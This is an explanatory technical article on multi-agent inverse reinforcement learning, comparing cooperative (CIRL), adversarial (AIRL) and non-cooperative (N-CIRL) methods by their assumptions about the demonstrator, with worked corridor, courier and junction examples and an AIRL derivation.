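# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: cooperative and adversarial methods and what they assume about the other agent

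## Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes or the movements of a robot arm under a skilled operator. They express the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving it. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality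 of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The demonstrator is the agent whose objective is unknown, and the learner is the agent or algorithm that infers it. Early IRL methods assumed that the demonstrator was an expert who acts well and ignores the learner. But a person may exaggerate a movement to teach, a rival may want the learner to guess wrong, several drivers at a junction all react to each other, and a beginner's behaviour changes with practice. Multi-agent IRL covers these cases, and each method's performance is limited by the accuracy of its assumption about the demonstrator.

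### A robot in a corridor

A small robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of three cells, numbered from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 3. The robot's position is the *state*. In cells 1 and 2 it has two *actions*, left and right. The *transition* rule gives the next state for each state and action. Each action moves the robot one cell, except that going left in cell 1 leaves it in place because of the wall. Transitions can involve chance (a wheel might slip one time in ten), but in this corridor they do not. The step into the dock earns a *reward* of 10, and every other step earns 0. After docking, the robot stays there and earns 0.

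The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always go right". The *value* of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can.

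Under the best policy, cell 2 is worth 10 and cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left from either cell earns nothing and puts the robot in cell 1 a step later, so that action is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going right is therefore worth 1.9 points more than going left in cell 2 and 0.9 more in cell 1. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

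### Why infer a reward when copying is easier

An observer who knows the layout and the discount factor, but not the rewards, watches the robot go right twice and has to infer the rewards from those moves. This is an example of the IRL problem, which is to take an MDP without its reward function, plus a demonstrator's behaviour, and find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or close to it.

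An engineer who only wants a second robot to do the same thing could skip inferring rewards and use behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that its standard weakness is covariate shift. Small errors carry the clone into states that are rare or absent in the demonstrations, where its errors grow. One remedy, which works only while the expert is available, is to run the clone, ask the expert for the right action in every state it reached, and retrain on the enlarged dataset.

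A change in the environment itself is a more serious problem for the clone. Suppose a technician swaps two wires, so that the commands "left" and "right" each drive the robot the opposite way. The clone keeps issuing "right" and sits against the wall in cell 1. A learner that has inferred the reward, 10 points for reaching the dock, can plan again with the new transitions and issue "left". Economists make the same argument about people. Rawat and Rust point out that Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour offers little basis for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated consumers' preferences and computed how the same consumers would act under other taxes.

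If conditions will stay the same, cloning the behaviour may well be better than inferring a reward from it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) concede in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL methods had generally been less efficient than direct imitation. Inferring a reward is worth the extra work only if it is close enough to the true one to guide good behaviour in new conditions, which is hard to achieve.

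### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If every state in the corridor, including the dock, has the same reward c, every policy collects c + 0.9c + 0.81c + ... = 10c, so going right, going left and tossing a coin are all optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no sequence of experiments on an optimal agent can rule it out. Ng and Russell had already treated this degeneracy as the central difficulty. Their heuristic was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

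That heuristic disposes of constant rewards but leaves a subtler ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This operation is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policy for every choice of Φ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves it. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the MDP, any other transformation may change the optimal policy.

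We can check this result in the corridor, and a perverse potential makes it clearer. Let Φ be 20 in cell 1 and 0 in cells 2 and 3.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left (stays in 1) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | 8.1 | −11.9 |
| Cell 1, right (to 2) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | 9 | −11 |
| Cell 2, left (to 1) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
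| Cell 2, right (to dock) | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 | 10 |

Right is still the better action in both cells, although someone who saw only the shaped rewards would conclude that the robot prefers cell 1, since returning there earns 18 and leaving loses 20. The 18 points for going back are cancelled when the robot leaves one step later, because the discounted loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying in cell 1 forever earns −2 a step, a discounted total of −20, which is worse than the −11 for heading to the dock. In general, the potentials cancel along any path except for the one at its start, so every action in state s loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the ranking of actions cannot change.

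An observer who recovered the shaped rewards would thus fit the behaviour perfectly, even though those rewards look like the reverse of the true ones. This does no harm while the corridor stays the same, but when the transitions change, a shaped reward can lead to the wrong actions. Fu and colleagues set out to solve this problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe another gap in the evidence in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards may agree in every state the demonstrator visited but differ in states it never visited.

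### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the robot acts optimally. People make mistakes, and under this assumption a single mistaken step to the left would rule out the true reward. The usual fix is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action gets close to one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The model also underlies the usual way of learning from people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

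In cell 2 of the corridor, right is worth 10 and left 8.1. With two actions the formula reduces to the gap between them:

- At β = 1, the probability of right is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.9)) ≈ 0.87.
- At β = 0.1, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.19)) ≈ 0.55.

A robot with a low β, which means it chooses higher-valued actions less consistently, can have the same goal as one with a high β and hardly show it. Because β always multiplies the values, doubling every reward and halving β gives identical behaviour, so an observer cannot infer from choices alone both how strong the agent's preferences are and how carefully it acts on them. A low β describes an agent that keeps failing to optimise, not one that is still learning. To represent learning, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption that the agent's estimates converge on the true rewards.

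A robot's mistakes give information about its reward. Under a constant reward, all actions are equally valuable, so the Boltzmann model predicts that the robot will go right half the time. A robot that goes right 87% of the time therefore rules out a constant reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) generalises this point to a wider class of penalties on overly deterministic policies. Behaviour still can't reveal whether a reward has been shaped, because the gaps between action values in the table are 0.9 and 1.9 under both sets of rewards, which makes the choice probabilities the same too.

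Behaviour in the corridor cannot determine the rewards uniquely because it supplies only two numbers, the probability of going right in each cell, while the learner must infer four rewards. The two missing numbers, Φ(1) and Φ(2), can take any value. Rawat and Rust describe how economists resolve this with an "anchor", an action whose reward they already know in each state. Suppose the observer knows that β = 1 and that going left has a reward of 0. The log odds of right against left then give the differences in Q between the two actions, 0.9 in cell 1 and 1.9 in cell 2. Left in cell 1 leads back to cell 1, whose value is that of going right, so Q(1, left) = 0.9 × (Q(1, left) + 0.9), which gives Q(1, left) = 8.1. The remaining rewards are then 10 for docking and 0 for the step from cell 1 to cell 2. A wrong anchor gives wrong rewards that fit the data equally well. Another solution is to vary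 the environment. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent under two sufficiently different transition rules determines the rewards up to a constant.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Boltzmann rationality treats each action separately. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar idea to whole paths. It describes each path by its features (for a taxi trip, the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind) and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths match the average features of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy (the most spread-out one) because it adds no preference that the data do not require. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path under this distribution is proportional to the exponential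 of its total reward.

The algorithm fits the weights iteratively, starting from a guess. In each iteration, it works backwards through the states to get the action probabilities that the current weights imply, then forwards to calculate how often the resulting policy would encounter each feature. It raises a feature's weight if the demonstrator encounters that feature more often than the policy does, and lowers it if the demonstrator encounters it less often. It stops when the policy's feature counts match the demonstrator's.

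The two models can assign different probabilities to the same route. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the others a quarter each, although the driver has no reason to favour any of them. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, training on a fifth of the usable trips and predicting the other 7,403. The path model's likeliest route covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, the action model's 77.3%, and the fastest route by expected travel time 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from inferring a reward, and less from the choice of noise model.

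When transitions are random, the entropy of a whole path includes randomness from the environment as well as from the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising this entropy biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The later version, maximum *causal* entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. It models a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. The resulting policy again has the Boltzmann form, but its values now account for the agent's later random choices. The value of a state is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over its actions, instead of the largest Q, as in the ordinary definition.

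Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption: the agent always picks the best action, but the observer can't see some of its reasons. If a demonstrator occasionally steps to the left, it may have made a mistake, or it may have taken a sensible detour for a reason the observer can't see. The choice probabilities are the same under both explanations, so they can't be used to decide between them. The difference might matter a good deal when the learner is meant to help the demonstrator.

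### Games, beliefs and two senses of "adversarial"

If a second robot enters the corridor, the best move for each robot may depend on what the other does. A *Markov game* is an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward function, whose joint actions determine the next state. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Agents also act on incomplete information. A *belief* is a probability distribution over whatever an agent cannot see. For example, an observer might think a dock is equally likely to be at the left or the right end, then see a robot with β = 1 step right from the middle cell. The robot takes that step with probability 0.87 if the dock is on the right and 0.13 if it is on the left, so the observer's belief that the dock is on the right rises from 0.5 to 0.87. A *partially observable Markov decision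 process* (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent sees only part of the state and must choose actions based on its belief. The unseen part can be a demonstrator's reward function.

"Adversarial" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), it describes a training procedure with two competing networks. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from a policy's, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator does not compete with either network and may be friendly. In the other sense, the demonstrator is an opponent whose goals conflict with the learner's and who may have a reason to mislead it. AIRL does not protect against such an opponent, because Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy.

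The field's three main methods appeared between 2016 and 2019. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked how a robot could learn to serve a person's objectives. They objected to standard IRL because a robot that learns its owner wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself, and because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. They proposed cooperative IRL (CIRL), a game in which the person and robot share a reward that only the person knows. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial IRL (AIRL) in 2017 to avoid writing reward functions by hand. They built on a 2016 proposal by Chelsea Finn and colleagues to recast maximum-entropy IRL as a contest between networks, which had performed very poorly when they implemented it directly on whole trajectories. Non-cooperative IRL (N-CIRL), from 2019, keeps CIRL's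 one informed and one uninformed player but makes the game zero-sum.

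## Deciding what kind of agent is being observed

Every IRL method contains a model of the demonstrator, which is a rule giving the probability of each action under each reward the demonstrator might have. Someone has to choose this rule before the learner can infer anything from the data. Two learners with different models can infer different rewards from the same behaviour, even if neither makes a calculation error.

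### One trip, four conclusions

In an invented example, a courier leaves a depot for either a café or a library, and an observer gives each destination a prior probability of 1/2. Two roads lead out of the depot. Both are equally short to the café, but only the north road is short to the library. The courier takes the north road.

Let p be the probability that a courier bound for the library goes north, and q the probability that a courier bound for the café does. Bayes' rule then gives

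P(library, given north) = ½p / (½p + ½q) = p / (p + q)

The equal priors cancel, leaving only p and q. The trip itself doesn't reveal either number, so the observer has to get them from a model of the courier.

| Model of the courier | p | q | Probability of "library" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who ignores the observer | 1 | 1/2 | 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Teacher who goes south when bound for the café | 1 | 0 | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 |
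| Opponent who goes north in both cases | 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Novice who picks at random half the time | 3/4 | 1/2 | (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 0.6 |

The expert always takes a shortest road and tosses a coin when both are equally short. The novice behaves like the expert half the time and tosses a coin the other half, so p = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4 and q = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2.

The teacher's habit comes from considering what the observer will infer. An observer who expects an expert would take a trip south as proof that the courier is going to the café, since no expert goes south to the library, but would be unsure after a trip north. A courier who is going to the café and wants the observer to know it therefore goes south, which is no longer than going north. Once the observer knows about this habit, a trip north can only mean that the courier is going to the library. The expert's 2/3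 is an instance of a general upper bound that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) derive in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* for observers who treat a person as working alone.

Hiding the destination carries no penalty either, but knowing that the agent is an opponent does not determine q, the share of café trips on which it goes north. If the opponent goes north on only some of those trips, the probability is 1 / (1 + q), which lies between 1/2 and 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a player who does not know the opponent's strategy cannot compute this probability, and their method finds the player's best strategy without it.

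More data will not necessarily correct a wrong model. Suppose the courier makes ten trips to the same unknown destination and goes north every time. An observer who assumes the courier is an expert puts the probability of "library" at 1 / (1 + (1/2)^10), or about 0.999. If the courier is the opponent, the correct probability is still 1/2. An observer who is unsure of the model can average over all four, giving each a prior of 1/4. The probability of "library" is then 0.65 after one trip and 0.75 after ten. Further trips north will not raise it above 0.75, because they never rule out an opponent on the way to the café.

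To tell the models apart, the observer needs trips whose destination is already known, perhaps from the courier's order book. On café trips the teacher never goes north, the opponent always does, and the expert and the novice each do so half the time. Library trips separate the expert from the novice, since the novice goes south on one in four and the expert never does. But an opponent who knows the observer has the order book has no reason to disguise the destination on those trips and may drive like an expert. The check works only if the courier doesn't know which trips the observer can verify.

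### Questions to settle before choosing a method

The neighbouring field of goal recognition, which works out which of several listed goals an agent is pursuing, has examined its own assumptions closely. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, identified 20 that researchers commonly make, often without stating them. When a paper leaves one unstated, the default is usually the simplest option, such as a single agent with one unchanging goal who has the same model of the world as the observer. For multi-agent IRL, five questions do most of the work of narrowing down the methods:

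1. Does the demonstrator know its own reward?
2. Does it know that the learner is watching?
3. Does it share the learner's payoff?
4. Does it respond to other agents?
5. Does it behave the same way over time?

Most methods assume that the demonstrator knows what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering a preference for thrillers. A recommendation system that treated those early choices as an expert's might infer a taste for variety. Not knowing one's reward is different from not knowing the environment. A courier may be sure the library is the goal but wrong about which road is short. Masters and Vered point out that an agent acting optimally by its own estimate of costs can look irrational to an observer with a different estimate. A courier who never corrects a wrong map violates the assumptions of every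 method in the table at the end of this section.

Researchers have used "noise" for two different problems. One is an error in the record, such as a faulty GPS log that puts a courier on the wrong road. The other is an inefficient action that the agent really took. Boltzmann rationality describes only inefficient actions, so a faulty log needs a model of the sensor instead.

Whether the demonstrator knows about the learner is an old question. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished two cases in 1981. In *keyhole* recognition, the observer watches an agent's normal actions. In *intended* recognition, the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand. Later researchers added agents that deliberately obstruct the observer. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, found that the vast majority of plan-recognition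 methods were built for the keyhole case. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, also call it the most common assumption and say that it has left many leading algorithms vulnerable to misdirection.

The keyhole assumption also covers an agent that knows about the observer but carries on as usual. For example, a driver whose employer logs every route may well drive no differently. The assumption therefore depends on whether being watched changes what the demonstrator does, which is harder to find out than whether the demonstrator has been told.

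If being watched changes how a demonstrator behaves, the direction of the change depends on the payoffs. A demonstrator who gains when the learner understands has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward. If the learner's understanding hurts the demonstrator, it has a reason to hide its goal or fake another. Zhang and colleagues cite Operation Fortitude, the Allied campaign in the Second World War to mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade Europe. If the demonstrator doesn't know it is being watched, the payoffs hardly matter to the inference, because a rival who is unaware of the observer has no reason to drive differently from a friend.

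Many relationships lie between CIRL's identical payoffs and N-CIRL's opposed ones. A customer may want a car dealer to learn which car would suit the family, but not the highest price the family would pay. Neither method's assumptions fit that customer, who has reason to reveal only part of the reward.

Other agents can change what an observer should infer from an action, even when nobody is teaching or hiding anything. Suppose a delivery van blocks the south road, so the courier would go north whatever the destination. Then p and q are both 1, and the probability of "library" is 1/2, the same as for the opponent. An observer who didn't record the van would compute 2/3. Masters and Vered warn that "multi-agent" is ambiguous because it can mean inferring the goals of several agents or the goal of one agent among others.

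It also matters whether the demonstrator responds to the learner. In multi-agent AIRL, the demonstrators respond to each other, and may cooperate or compete, while the learner works from a recording of them. In CIRL and N-CIRL, the learner's actions affect what the demonstrator does next.

Behaviour can change over time because the demonstrator improves, because its goal changes, or because it reacts to the learner. Improvement changes how much each action reveals. If the novice picks at random a fraction ε of the time, the probability of "library" after a trip north is (2 − ε) / (3 − ε). This rises from 1/2 for a complete beginner (ε = 1) to 0.6 at ε = 1/2 and 2/3 for an expert (ε = 0). Later trips are better evidence than early ones, so the learner needs to know their order.

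Researchers have paid less attention to changes of goal. Masters and Vered list an unchanging goal among the implicit defaults and note that work on changing goals, which Baker and colleagues began in 2005, does not seem to have caught on. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in computer security, where one attacker may want payment details and the next may want to shut down machinery. A defender who has inferred a goal from old attack records may then protect the wrong part of the network. In N-CIRL, the defender learns during the attack instead of relying on those records, but the method assumes that the attacker's goal stays fixed until the attack ends.

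A demonstrator can also change its behaviour while its goal and skill stay the same. In CIRL, the person's best action may depend on what the robot already believes. For example, a courier who has convinced the observer about the destination no longer needs to choose roads that reveal it.

### Matching the answers to a method

The available data may rule out a method whatever kind of agent is being observed. CIRL and N-CIRL require the learner to act and see how the demonstrator responds, so recordings alone are not enough. They also require both players to start from the same known prior over possible rewards. AIRL can use recordings, but it also needs a real or simulated environment in which to run its trial policies.

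Multi-agent AIRL also needs a simulator, as well as recordings of what all the agents did at each moment. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each in their tests. They assume that the demonstrators' policies form the only equilibrium of a particular kind, in which each agent makes Boltzmann-rational choices given what the others do. Methods for demonstrators that are still learning need the states and actions in time order, but not the rewards the demonstrator received. These methods assume either that the demonstrator's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero, or that the demonstrator is a Boltzmann-rational agent whose estimates converge.

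Some demonstrators fit more than one row of the table. A trainee surgeon who slows down to show a robot each stitch is both learning and teaching, and no single row covers both. "Not relevant" in the payoff column means the method assumes the demonstrator is not reacting to the learner, so it doesn't matter how their payoffs are related.

| Method | Knows its reward? | Reacts to being watched? | Shares the learner's payoff? | Responds to other agents? | Same over time? | What the method assumes and needs |
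|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Yes | No | Not relevant | No | Yes | Assumes near-optimal choices with Boltzmann noise; needs recorded trajectories and an environment for trial runs |
| Multi-agent AIRL | Yes | No | Not relevant | Yes, to the other demonstrators | Yes | Assumes a unique noisy equilibrium; needs joint recordings of all agents and a simulator |
| CIRL | Yes | Yes | Yes, fully | Yes, to the learner | Goal fixed, actions may adapt | Assumes a common prior over rewards; needs live interaction in which each side sees the other's actions |
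| N-CIRL | Yes | Yes | No, exactly opposed | Yes, to the learner | Goal fixed, actions may adapt | Assumes a common prior over the opponent's goals; needs live interaction in which each side sees the other's actions |
| Methods for learning demonstrators | Not at first | No | Not relevant | No | No, it improves | Assume shrinking losses or converging estimates; need states and actions in time order |

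## Training a reward model with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

AIRL suits a demonstrator that knows its goal, acts close to optimally and ignores the learner. Fu and colleagues built it for tasks such as making a simulated four-legged robot run, where the state is a long list of joint angles and speeds and the transition rule is unknown. The maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues ran on taxi routes can't handle such tasks because its normalizing constant becomes impossible to compute.

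### The sum over all paths

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. The model gives a path τ the probability

p(τ) = P(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the path under the current θ, and P(τ) is the probability that the environment responds to the path's actions with the path's states. Z is the sum of P(τ) exp(R(τ)) over every possible path, which makes the probabilities add up to one. P(τ) does not depend on θ, so after taking logarithms the learner has to maximise

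(average of R(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z

With the first term alone, the learner could do well by giving huge rewards to everything. The second term penalises a reward that also makes other paths look good. But there are often too many paths to list. A robot with two actions and 50 steps has 2^50 action sequences, more than 10^15, and a robot with continuous joint forces has infinitely many. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths by sweeping backwards through the states. This requires a manageable number of states and a known transition rule. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses AIRL to avoid both requirements.

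Improving θ in small steps requires only the gradient of log Z. This equals the average gradient of R(τ) over paths drawn from the model, so samples can replace the sum over all paths. In 2016, Finn and colleagues proposed training a policy to supply the samples and weighting each one to correct for the difference between the policy's distribution over paths and the model's. The policy only has to act in the environment, so the method works without a formula for the transitions.

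### A discriminator that contains the policy

AIRL trains the reward through a classification task. The discriminator looks at one step and estimates the probability D that it came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's current policy π:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The function f is a trainable score, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the action, which the algorithm looks up. The more often the policy takes an action, the higher the score that action needs to be classified as the demonstrator's.

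This form comes from comparing whole paths. The ideal classifier's log odds for a path are the log of the ratio between the path's probability under the model and its probability under the policy. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, leaving the sum of f − log π over the steps, plus a constant. Finn and colleagues' design classifies the whole path at once, but Fu and colleagues found that such a classifier easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal, so AIRL classifies each step separately.

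*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the exact classifier for a single step would also depend on how often each source reaches that state. The shortcut of leaving this out works because it still gives the discriminator and the policy the right training signals.

The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Record the demonstrator's trajectories, and start with an untrained policy and discriminator.
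2. Run the policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to label each step "demonstrator" or "policy". This adjusts f.
4. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 2.

Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f) / π, so the reward in step 4 is f − log π. The term −log π is a bonus for unlikely actions, and its average is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus its own entropy, as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes the demonstrator does.

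In the taxi study, the researchers chose by hand which features of a route the model should match. A discriminator instead learns which differences between real and simulated behaviour are most informative. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, with enough data, a logistic discriminator weights these differences optimally, and they take this to be why adversarial methods can handle high-dimensional problems.

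### One junction in numbers

Suppose the demonstrator, at a junction, takes the motorway with probability 0.8 and the back road with probability 0.2. The current policy takes each half the time, and f has already reached the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities. (Logarithms here are natural.)

| Action | Demonstrator | Policy | f | D | Policy's reward, f − log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
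| Motorway | 0.8 | 0.5 | log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 | 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62 | log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 |
| Back road | 0.2 | 0.5 | log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 | log 0.4 ≈ −0.92 |

We can check D by counting. If the demonstrator and the policy each pass the junction ten times, the demonstrator takes the motorway eight times and the policy takes it five times, so the probability that a motorway trip is the demonstrator's is 8/13, or about 0.62.

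The rewards push the policy towards the motorway only until it takes the motorway 80% of the time. A policy that took it 95% of the time would earn log(0.8 / 0.95) ≈ −0.17 there and log(0.2 / 0.05) ≈ 1.39 on the back road, which would push it back towards the back road. At 0.8 and 0.2, both rewards are zero. D is then 0.8 / 1.6 = 1/2 for the motorway and 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2 for the back road, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. Training ends with f still at −0.22 for the motorway and −1.61 for the back road.

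### Why this f is tied to the training environment

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) is the value of the state. This difference is the action's *advantage*, which measures how good the action is compared with the state's overall value, taking future rewards into account.

The motorway's lead of 1.39 over the back road could therefore come from a pleasant drive or from the place the road leads to. If roadworks divert the motorway to a different place, f will still score it higher. At this stage AIRL has cloned the demonstrator's behaviour and expressed it as a reward. Kang notes that the advantage contains no more information than the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which an observer could have estimated by counting trips.

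Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a three-state example, retold here as a cart in a hall. Button a sends the cart to room A and button b sends it to room B, and from either room it returns to the hall. Leaving room A earns 1, leaving room B earns −1, and leaving the hall earns 0. We can shape this reward with a potential of 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 in the hall, using γ = 1 for simplicity.

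| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, button a (to room A) | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Hall, button b (to room B) | 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 |
| Room A, back to the hall | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Room B, back to the hall | −1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |

Under either reward, a round trip through room A earns 1 and a round trip through room B earns −1, so the learner presses button a. Then an electrician swaps the wires, and button a sends the cart to room B. A learner with the true reward switches to button b, but one with the shaped reward keeps pressing a because its table still lists 1 for that button. Each round trip now loses 1 under the true reward but still counts as a gain under the shaped reward.

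Shaping causes this failure only because the learner attached the shaped reward to the button. If the learner recalculated the potentials from the room the cart actually reaches, the shaping would still cancel after the swap. An advantage function has the same problem, because it scores each action based on where that action used to lead.

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* from a set of transition rules if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every rule in the set. The shaped table is *entangled* because it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under the old wiring but not under the new.

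### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

To get a disentangled reward, Fu and colleagues replace the single function f with two trainable functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. In the cart's hall, g gives both buttons the same number, so it cannot reproduce the 1 and the −1 from the shaped table. Only h can account for the demonstrator's preference for button a, by giving room A a higher potential than room B. After training, the learner throws away h and the old policy and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

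Whether g is the true reward depends on whether the data allow only one split. Suppose that the true reward r depends only on the state, that transitions involve no chance, and that training has brought f all the way to the advantage. Then for every step in the environment

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Take two steps that start in the same state and end in different ones. Everything that depends on s is the same in both, so h must differ from V by the same amount at both endpoints. Fu and colleagues call two such endpoints linked, and they require that chains of links connect all the states. The difference between h and V is then a single constant c. Kang works out the result exactly:

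h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, for example, g is 0.5 too high everywhere and h is 5 too high. The two errors cancel in f, because 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0. So g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

The corridor from the first section satisfies the linking condition. Cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, and cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, which connects all three. But the corridor breaks a different condition because its reward is given for the step into the dock, and so depends on the action as well as the state. The cart's reward depends only on the state, but no state leads both to the hall and to a room, so the hall is not linked to the rooms. A "wait" button in the hall would fix this. Kang shows that recovery can fail if any one of the conditions is not met.

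### What AIRL assumes about the demonstrator

The derivation assumes that the recorded choices are samples from one fixed policy that is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense. Fu and colleagues satisfied this assumption by collecting demonstrations from policies that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward and then frozen.

Training does not reveal when the assumption is false, because D falls to 1/2 once the learner's policy matches the recorded behaviour, whatever produced that behaviour. Suppose half of the trips through the junction come from the expert and half from a novice who picks a road at random. The motorway's share in the pooled record is then 0.65, and its lead over the back road in f shrinks from 1.39 to log(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62. The learned reward therefore implies only a weak preference for the motorway. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) gives this as the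 reason for a different method when demonstrators vary in skill and nobody has labelled the good ones. AIRL also does not use the order of the trips, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who improves from a mixture of good and bad ones.

A demonstrator who reacts to being watched causes a different error. The teaching courier goes south whenever the destination is the café, so the learner would give the south road a high score although it is no shorter. If an opponent pretends to pursue a goal, the learner would infer a reward for that goal. If the demonstrator is responding to other agents, f includes the effects of their habits as though they were part of the environment, a problem that multi-agent AIRL addresses.

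The learner also needs to run its policy in the same environment as the demonstrator, because otherwise the transition probabilities don't cancel. If the demonstrations come from a real car and the policy's runs come from a simulator, the discriminator may tell them apart by differences in tyre grip, which have nothing to do with what the driver wants.

### The difference from GAIL

AIRL grew out of GAIL, an imitation method introduced in Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Like AIRL, GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator, so that the policy matches as closely as possible how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action. GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier whose formula does not include π.

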